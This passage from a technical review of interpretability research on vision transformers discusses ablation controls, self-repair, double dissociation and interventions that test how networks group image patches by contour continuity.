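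To correct for this, one can divide each drop by the probe's accuracy above chance:

$$\text{rescaled drop} = \frac{A - A'}{A - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

Both rescaled drops in the example are 0.20, so the difference disappears. This correction assumes that general damage is proportional, which may not be true. A result that appears in both the raw and rescaled drops would be more convincing than one that appears in only one of them.

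Accuracy near 100 per cent can also hide damage. Suppose ablation lowers the score for a same-object pair from 4 to 1. The probe's estimated probability falls from 0.98 to 0.73, but accuracy doesn't change because the pair is still classified as "same object". On a scrambled image, a smaller fall, from 0.5 to −0.5, would change the classification. Measuring the average score, or the log-probability of the correct answer, would detect both changes.

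In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) tested for general damage more directly. They calculated how mean ablation changed a block's output, shuffled that change among the output's channels, and applied the shuffled version in place of the original. It was the same size and applied at the same place, but no longer matched what the block had computed.

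The test used 50,000 ImageNet photographs. In DeiT-Small, a standard vision transformer, ablating an attention layer lowered classification accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled change did. In the smallest MambaVision, which combines attention with another method of passing information between patches, the average difference between the ablation and the shuffled change was close to zero. Most of the accuracy loss in that model depended on where the change entered the network.

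The same control would suit continuity heads. If shuffled changes were as selective as the real ablation, the selectivity would probably come from general disruption. Shuffling can put large values where the network normally has small ones, so Kousar and Zia also tried flipping the signs of randomly chosen values without changing their sizes.

Another option is to choose random heads about as important to the network overall as the continuity heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) searched 5,000 random sets of three heads in GPT-2 small and kept the 16 that best matched the heads under study in depth, damage to the task and change in the model's output. An experimenter could match random sets to the continuity heads by how much ablating them changes the network's final activations on ordinary photographs.

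### Redundancy and self-repair

If ablating continuity heads has no effect, other heads may have made up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, and most of the evidence comes from language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that later layers often reduce the damage from an ablation by changing their contributions. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair for many individual heads in later layers, but it was incomplete.

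In an example from Gong and colleagues, three heads help GPT-2 small choose "Mary" to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Removing these heads reduced the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads nearly tripled their contribution. Removing both groups together had 1.9 times the effect of removing each separately and adding the results.

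To find backups, Gong and colleagues measured how much each remaining head's importance grew after they removed the main heads. This measure ranked a known backup head above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The best method that used only the intact model did so 67 per cent of the time. When they removed the matched sets of random heads instead, the figure fell to about 40 per cent, so the backups were responding to the loss of particular heads and not to general damage.

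*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair does not require a backup to switch on. Some components always subtract from another component's signal, and subtract less when that signal weakens. Suppose a head adds 10 to a score and a later component subtracts 4 in response. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 6 instead of 10. In this case the ablation correctly measures the head's net effect, whereas a backup that switches on would make it understate how much the intact network relies on the head.

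Ahmad and colleagues tested this by gradually weakening a signal in four language models. Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change. The same test would work for a continuity head if we replaced its output with $\mu_{h,i} + \lambda\,\delta_{h,i}(x)$ and lowered $\lambda$ from 1 (no ablation) to 0 (mean ablation). A later head that suddenly became active below some value of $\lambda$ would look more like a backup.

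Redundancy seems to vary among models that process images. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examined answers that changed when the researchers ablated a group of heads in a vision-language model. For 85.5 per cent of these answers in Qwen-VL 7B, no single head could change the answer, compared with 35.3 per cent in PaliGemma 3B. In MambaVision, Kousar and Zia found that removing all blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the total from removing each block separately. Shuffled changes of the same size compounded much less, so general damage did not explain most of the excess.

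*SHViT* (2024) found that later heads in a version of DeiT-Small were substantially redundant, and that removing early heads did more harm. This is somewhat encouraging for tests of continuity heads, which are mostly in early layers. But many networks have more than five plausible continuity heads, and those left in place could still do the same work.

One remedy is to ablate 5, 10 and then 20 continuity heads, with matched random sets each time. The random sets are essential because removing many heads causes general damage. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports that removing 184 random control heads from the 720 in GPT-2-large reduced the behaviour under test by 20 to 24 per cent. Another remedy is to hold later heads at their pre-ablation outputs so that they cannot compensate.

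### A stricter test in vision-language models

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, applied several of these checks to vision-language models. Earlier researchers had selected heads that attend to the part of an image that a question is about, much as Tartaglini and Lepori selected heads that attend to a patch that completes a contour. Kadir and Sonntag tested how much the selection depends on the scoring method and whether the model needs the selected heads.

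They showed Qwen3-VL-8B strips of six pictures and ranked its heads by how much attention they gave to a target picture. They varied three parts of the method:

- The question gave the picture's position, or described an object in it ("Find the truck.").
- They measured attention from the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the question or the tokens of the answer. A token is a word or part of a word.
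- The pictures were comic panels or photographs.

"Continuity, Similarity and Proximity" uses 12 scoring methods and keeps the top 100 heads from each, about 9 per cent of the total. Two random halves of the same data agreed on 96 to 99 of these heads. The median overlap was 84 heads when the type of picture changed, 55 when the question changed, and 49 when attention was measured in a different place.

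The continuity sensitivity index involves similar choices, such as using the largest attention among the neighbours instead of the average. If another reasonable choice changed most of the top five heads, it would be unclear which set to ablate.

To test whether the selected heads were necessary, Kadir and Sonntag blocked their attention to a photograph while the model chose among four descriptions of it. They measured how much the probability of the correct answer dropped, then subtracted the drop when the photograph showed something unrelated. The resulting difference was larger for all four sets of heads selected from question tokens than for 20 layer-matched random sets, but not for any of the four sets selected from the last token.

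With only 20 random sets, no result could remain significant after correction for 12 tests, so the paper drew 250 for the two strongest selected sets. Those two had necessity scores of 0.116 and 0.126, which were 17 to 19 standard deviations above the random average of about zero. The corrected p-value was 0.048, the lowest possible with 250 random sets and 12 tests.

Kadir and Sonntag also checked for general damage. The model was already close to chance with an unrelated photograph, so it had little accuracy to lose, a problem that scrambled images can also cause for a probe. They therefore tested sets of heads chosen to disrupt the model, including all the heads in three neighbouring layers and random sets of up to 400 heads. None of these sets scored above 0.025.

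The 100 heads that attended most to images scored −0.002, so attending to the image was not enough to make a head necessary. The equivalent control for continuity would be to ablate the five heads that attend most to neighbouring patches, whether or not the edges join.

With only 20 heads, necessity was smaller but still higher than for any of the random sets. The two strongest sets scored 0.160 and 0.145 when enlarged to 160 heads. The main effect also appeared in two other models, but was weaker.

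The other test was steering, in which Kadir and Sonntag forced the selected heads to attend to one picture in a grid of four. They compared the probability of the correct answer when the heads attended to the right picture with the probability when they attended to a wrong one. No selected set clearly beat its random sets. One of the two most necessary sets scored 0.148, almost the same as its random sets' average of 0.147. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, so comparing a selected set with only one random set, as two earlier studies had done, would reveal very little.

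The necessity test therefore distinguished some of the selected heads from random ones, but steering did not. The steering result applies to the very strong setting used in earlier work. In a small pilot with weaker steering, the two strongest sets of selected heads scored 0.869 and 0.789 and beat all five of their random sets, but five are too few to show whether weaker steering reliably separates selected heads from random ones. Mean ablation also tests necessity, so these findings support the kind of test Tartaglini and Lepori chose, though with many more controls.

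### A double dissociation between continuity and similarity

The most decisive design would compare two sets of heads on two kinds of grouping. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, call this a double dissociation. In neuroscience, this means that damage to one brain region impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse. It is the field's gold standard for showing that two functions use separable parts of the brain.

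To test for a double dissociation in grouping, an experimenter would select one set of heads with the continuity index and another with a similarity index. In the continuity images, two identical objects would lie close together, so colour could not separate them. In the similarity images, the objects would have different colours but scrambled outlines. The existing scrambled images would not work because both objects have the same colour. The table gives invented drops in accuracy that would show a double dissociation.

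| Heads ablated | Drop on continuity images (points) | Drop on similarity images (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity heads | 10 | 1 |
| Similarity heads | 1 | 9 |
| Matched random heads | 1 | 1 |

If the continuity images were just easier to disrupt, ablating the similarity heads would also lower the probe's accuracy more on those images than on the similarity images. The reverse pattern, with a larger drop on the similarity images, rules out that explanation. Before ablation, the experimenter could adjust the colour difference until the probe was about equally accurate on both kinds of image, to avoid ceiling effects.

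No one seems to have published this test for grouping cues in a vision transformer. Tartaglini and Lepori leave the search for similarity heads to future work. The closest result may be in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), which studied a network that generates images from text. Ablating one head's attention to words about spatial relations reduced correct relations from 67 to 33 per cent. Ablating another head's attention to words about objects reduced correct shapes from 90 to 76 per cent. Other heads had little effect on either measure. The two ablations blocked attention to different words, so they do not show what removing each head completely would do.

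A double dissociation may be hard to find if the same heads respond to both cues. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for sets of heads whose removal would produce different language impairments. Across 13 pairs of sets, the overlap was 517 heads, about three times the 165 expected by chance, although ties in the rankings accounted for some of the overlap. A grouping experiment could put any shared heads in a separate set and test whether the remaining heads dissociate.

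Even if ablating whole heads did not separate continuity from similarity, the model could still process the two cues through different combinations of activation values in the same heads. Saha and colleagues found a similar separation in a recurrent network trained on several cognitive tasks. Their index of double dissociation was zero when they removed individual units and 0.47 when they removed combinations of units found by a learned linear transformation. The same approach could test whether continuity and similarity are separable within heads that respond to both.

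## Interventions measured on the model's own output

Ablating continuity heads measures their effect on a probe, which is not part of the network. Other researchers have intervened in vision transformers and measured the effect on filled-in images, segmentation or the training loss. These measurements are better evidence of what a network uses than a probe's results, but only one experiment tests whether a contour lines up.

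Masked autoencoders suit this approach because they learn by predicting the pixels of hidden patches. An encoder processes the visible patches, and a separate decoder makes the predictions. In the Base size, the encoder has the 144 attention heads that Tartaglini and Lepori scored for continuity. The decoder has another 128, in eight layers of 16.

### Filling in a hidden piece of contour

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, had already made coloured maps of an MAE network's activations for a dotted curve. The blank gaps along the curve had much the same colour as the dots. This fits grouping by continuity, but the pattern may have no effect on what the network fills in.

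Li, Lin and colleagues, a group that included three of those researchers, then intervened in the decoder of an MAE-Base network that they had trained further on natural images. They hid a patch in the middle of a contour and measured the average squared error of the colours the network predicted there. The visible pieces on either side of the gap lay on one line in aligned images and were out of line with each other in disrupted images.

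*Continuity, Similarity and Proximity* ranks the decoder heads by swapping activations between the aligned and disrupted versions of 24 images. For example, an image might have an error of 82 when disrupted and 56 when aligned. Copying a head's output from the aligned version into the disrupted one might lower the error to 79, and the reverse copy might raise it to 58. If the score is the sum of the two effects, this head scores 3 + 2 = 5. A head that raised the error by 2 in both directions would score −2 + 2 = 0, so the ranking favours heads whose output depends on alignment over heads that are merely easy to disrupt.

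The researchers kept the ranking fixed, zeroed the top-ranked heads, and tested the network on 40 other aligned images. The last column below shows each rise in error as a share of the difference between aligned and disrupted images.

| Heads zeroed | Error (thousandths) | Share of the difference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.96 | 0 |
| 1 | 60.37 | 17 |
| 4 | 70.15 | 55 |
| 8 | 74.41 | 72 |
| 16 | 77.34 | 83 |
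| 24 | 79.02 | 90 |
| 32 | 80.68 | 96 |
| None, disrupted image | 81.69 | 100 |

With 32 heads zeroed, the network filled in an aligned contour about as badly as the intact network filled in a disrupted one. As more heads are zeroed, the error levels off just below the intact network's error on the disrupted contour, as we would expect if these heads supplied the benefit of alignment and little else. But the most influential heads are zeroed first, so the error would probably level off anyway.

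Li, Lin and colleagues do not compare this ablation with zeroing a random set of heads. Zeroing 32 random heads, a quarter of the decoder's total, might also raise the error substantially. Zeroing can also exaggerate a head's importance, and they acknowledge that the ablation may impair reconstruction in general. They report the error for disrupted images only with every head intact, so the results do not show whether the ablation selectively affects undisrupted images.

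They did use random controls in a related test with curved Kanizsa squares. In a Kanizsa figure, discs with pieces cut out are arranged so that people see a shape with no drawn edges. Zeroing the top-ranked heads generally damaged the filled-in boundary more than zeroing the same number of heads in 20 random orders. But they used the same 16 images to rank the heads and to test them, which favours the top-ranked heads.

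### Different heads for different completions

Li, Lin and colleagues also zeroed each of the 128 heads separately to test whether the same heads mattered for different tasks. They ranked the heads by the damage to contours and by two measures of how accurately the network placed the Kanizsa boundary. The two Kanizsa rankings shared 15 of their top 16 heads. The contour ranking shared none of its top 16 with either Kanizsa ranking, and its correlations with them across all 128 heads were weakly negative (−0.215 and −0.258).

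This is some evidence against the contour heads being important for everything, since such heads should rank highly on both tasks. It is weaker evidence that the network has separate heads for separate Gestalt rules, because two unrelated rankings of 128 heads would share two of their top 16 on average, and none about 10 per cent of the time.

The measures also differ, since the contour score depends on the colour of every pixel in the hidden patch, while the Kanizsa scores depend on where edges appear. Even on the same Kanizsa images, the ranking of heads by their effect on edge strength had correlations of only 0.278 and 0.227 with the other two rankings. Li, Lin and colleagues therefore caution against treating the results as evidence of dedicated heads for each rule. They add that heads outside the top 16 may still affect both tasks. The rankings come from zeroing heads one at a time,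 so they don't necessarily apply to the 32 heads selected by swapping activations.

### Local continuation against symmetry

The same paper uses two images to test continuity against symmetry: a cross with one arm hidden, and a circle with rounded lobes, one of which is hidden. In the cross, continuing the nearby edges closes the shape with a plain side, while making the shape symmetrical requires a fourth arm.

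Carrigan, Palmer and Kellman (2016), in *Differentiating Global and Local Contour Completion Using a Dot Localization Paradigm*, tested people with similar shapes. They told 16 people to complete the hidden edge by continuing the visible edges and another 16 to complete it symmetrically. A red dot flashed on the covered area for 50 milliseconds, and each person judged whether it fell inside or outside the hidden shape. People in the symmetry group were unsure over a range of positions about 0.4 to 0.5 degrees of visual angle wider than in the other group, and they agreed with one another much less. Carrigan and colleagues concluded that the visual system constructs a precise contour from local edges, whereas symmetry gives people only a rough idea of what is hidden.

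Li, Lin and colleagues measured the error between the region the network filled in and each of the two possible completions, using 72 variants of each shape. A lower error means a closer match. They tested the original MAE and two copies trained for 500 more rounds, one on natural images and the other on texforms, which keep an image's local statistics but scramble its overall arrangement.

| Shape | Network | Error from local completion | Error from symmetrical completion |
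|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | Original | 0.2245 | 0.0496 |
| Cross | Further training on natural images | 0.2690 | 0.0731 |
| Cross | Further training on texforms | 0.0074 | 0.2468 |
| Lobed circle | Original | 0.0735 | 0.0504 |
| Lobed circle | Further training on natural images | 0.0617 | 0.0666 |
| Lobed circle | Further training on texforms | 0.0218 | 0.1224 |

The original network usually restored the missing arm of the cross, so symmetry outweighed local continuation. Convexity cannot explain this, because a fourth arm gives the shape two more inward corners. Training on texforms reversed the result. The copy trained on natural images still restored the arm, so extra training alone did not cause the reversal. For lobed circles, symmetry outweighed local continuation only slightly in the original network, and texform training again moved the result towards local continuation. The relative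 strength of the cues therefore depends on both the shape and the training images, although each kind of training produced only one network.

The reversal for crosses could have occurred without texform training making continuity stronger. Where the two completions of a cross differ, the local one contains only background, so a network that had stopped restoring missing parts and filled the gap with background would score almost perfectly for local continuation. The crosses came in dark-on-light and light-on-dark versions, which rules out a bias towards one shade but not towards the background.

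Other results suggest that texform training did not entirely remove the ability to continue edges. In one example, a straight-sided Kanizsa square, the network trained on texforms recovered all of the missing boundary. When the sides bulged outwards, it recovered only 64 and 31 per cent at two levels of curvature, while the network trained on natural images still recovered all of it. A fairer test of the cues would include shapes where local continuation requires filling in a region as part of the object and symmetry requires leaving it as background.

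Li, Lin and colleagues also exchanged encoders and decoders between the two retrained networks. They scored the results on crosses with

$$P = \frac{E_{\text{local}} - E_{\text{symmetrical}}}{E_{\text{local}} + E_{\text{symmetrical}}}$$

where $E$ is the error from each completion, so 1 means a perfect symmetrical completion and −1 a perfect local one.

| Encoder | Natural-image decoder | Texform decoder |
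|---|---|---|
| Natural images | +0.831 | −0.589 |
| Texforms | −0.974 | −0.953 |

The network completed shapes symmetrically only when both its encoder and decoder had been trained on natural images. This could mean that the encoder represents the overall shape and the decoder must be able to use that representation. But an encoder and decoder from different networks may also be incompatible, and a mismatched pair that failed to restore the arm would again appear to favour local continuation.

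### Convexity in BEiT

Arnold and Gröbner studied a different conflict in BEiT, which predicts a visual code from a fixed set for each hidden patch instead of predicting its pixels. They generated 10,000 images of darts, four-sided shapes like an arrowhead with a notch in the back, and hid the notch. BEiT reliably filled the hidden area with the dart's colour, which made a convex triangle, rather than with background, which would have restored the concave dart.

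Because BEiT chooses among codes, Arnold and Gröbner could calculate how much each head directly supported either completion. They multiplied a head's output $o$ by the matrix $W$ that the network uses to score the codes:

$$\text{attribution} = (o^\top W)_{\text{figure}} - (o^\top W)_{\text{ground}}$$

The figure codes represent the colour of the dart, and the ground codes represent the background. If a head adds 0.3 to the figure score and 0.1 to the ground score, its attribution is 0.2 in favour of the triangle.

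Head 9 of the first layer, unusually for an early head, pushed slightly but consistently towards the triangle. Heads in later layers were more strongly divided, and one in the tenth layer pushed towards the notch. The running total stayed near zero until the last layer and then moved clearly towards the triangle.

Arnold and Gröbner then scaled the output of head 9 by different factors. The network's predicted probabilities were closer to those for a triangle at the head's normal strength, but closer to those for a dart at 0.3 times that strength, where the reconstructed images also showed the notch. The head's direct contribution was too small to decide the outcome, so most of its effect probably came through later layers. They call the head a "seed" that tips the later competition towards convexity.

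This is good evidence that the head affects how BEiT completes darts, but weaker evidence that it represents convexity. The head might spread the dart's colour into nearby hidden patches, and weakening it would then also leave more background in the notch. Hiding a patch in the middle of the dart would test this, because both completions require the dart's colour there. If the weakened network filled that patch with background too, the effect would not be specific to convexity. Arnold and Gröbner tried scaling several heads but describe the result for only this one, so it is also unclear how unusual that result is.

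The experiment provides very little evidence about continuity. Both completions have straight edges, and no condition changes how well visible edges line up. Even if head 9 has a high continuity sensitivity index, the dart images cannot show whether continuity explains its effect. Arnold and Gröbner acknowledge that they tested only one network and one kind of artificial shape.

### Shuffling object information in DINOv2

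In their shuffling experiment, Li, Salehi and colleagues disturbed information about objects rather than disturbing individual heads. They used their same-object probe to calculate a "binding vector" for each patch at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, where the probe worked best, and then shuffled these vectors among the patches.

The paper measures the effect of its interventions on semantic segmentation, instance segmentation and the DINO training loss. Semantic segmentation labels each patch by category, such as "car", while instance segmentation also separates one car from another. Both are scored as the overlap between predicted and true regions, divided by their combined area. The DINO loss is lower when the network produces matching outputs for different crops of one image.

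| Binding vectors shuffled | Semantic segmentation (%) | Instance segmentation (%) | DINO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14 | 35.14 | 0.6182 |
| Half | 41.03 | 31.39 | 0.6591 |
| All | 39.20 | 28.19 | 0.6749 |

Full shuffling reduced the instance score by 20 per cent and the semantic score by 11 per cent. The larger drop in the instance score would be expected if shuffling scrambles information about individual objects, because telling two cars apart depends on that information more than labelling them both "car" does.

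In another test, Li, Salehi and colleagues replaced each patch's binding vector with the average for its true object. Instance segmentation improved from 35.14 to 37.02 per cent, while semantic segmentation fell slightly, to 43.59. A random disturbance would be unlikely to improve the separation of objects, so the vectors seem to contain useful information about objects. But calculating the averages required the correct object outlines, which the network would not normally have.

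The segmentation scores come from a retrained component, so they are not strictly the network's own output. Because the component was retrained on shuffled vectors, unfamiliarity with them cannot by itself explain the fall in scores. The DINO loss, which is closer to what the network itself learned to do, rose by 9 per cent. However, the later layers received unfamiliar combinations of activations, which could raise the loss whatever information the vectors contained. Shuffling an equally large, randomly chosen part of the activations would show how much of the rise comes from this unfamiliarity.

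These results bear on whether the network uses object binding, but not on which cue produces it. Suppose one network groups patches by continuity and another by colour, and both store the result in the same kind of binding vector. Shuffling the vectors would damage both networks in the same way. To link the damage to continuity, an experimenter would have to use images in which only continuity separates the objects, or disable the continuity heads instead of shuffling the vectors.

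### What each measurement can establish

| Intervention and measurement | What a clear effect establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate continuity heads, measure a probe (Tartaglini and Lepori) | The heads help form the representation that the probe reads | Whether the network's own output depends on it |
| Zero decoder heads, measure a filled-in contour (Li, Lin and colleagues) | The heads affect the network's output for aligned contours | Whether they are specific to contours, and whether the network groups the visible pieces |
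| Scale one head, measure a filled-in dart (Arnold and Gröbner) | The head affects the choice between two completions | Whether its role is convexity or simply spreading colour |
| Shuffle binding vectors, measure segmentation or loss (Li, Salehi and colleagues) | Segmentation and the training objective are sensitive to the shuffled information | Which cue produced it, and how much of the effect is general damage |

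A probe measures grouping more directly than a filled-in image does, because a network could continue a line across a gap without representing the pieces on either side as one object.

Probes and interventions can also disagree. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could read the order of coloured squares from a model's image activations. To test whether the model's answer depended on this information, the researchers copied in activations from an image with the opposite order. Replacing only the patches on the squares did not reliably change the answer, but replacing the surrounding strips of background too switched it to the other colour. Much of the information the model used was therefore outside the objects, where a probe trained only on object patches would miss it.

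For continuity, MAE could be used to combine the two measurements. An experimenter could ablate the continuity heads in its encoder, then measure the same-object probe's performance and MAE's error in reconstructing a hidden piece of contour. The test would need both aligned and disrupted contours, and matched random heads would need to be ablated as a control. If both measures got worse mainly for aligned contours, the same heads would support grouping and affect the network's own output.

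A negative result would be harder to interpret. The encoder receives only the visible patches, so its heads cannot attend to the hidden patch and would have to link the pieces on either side of it. The continuity index measures attention between neighbouring patches, and a head that links only neighbours might contribute nothing across a gap.
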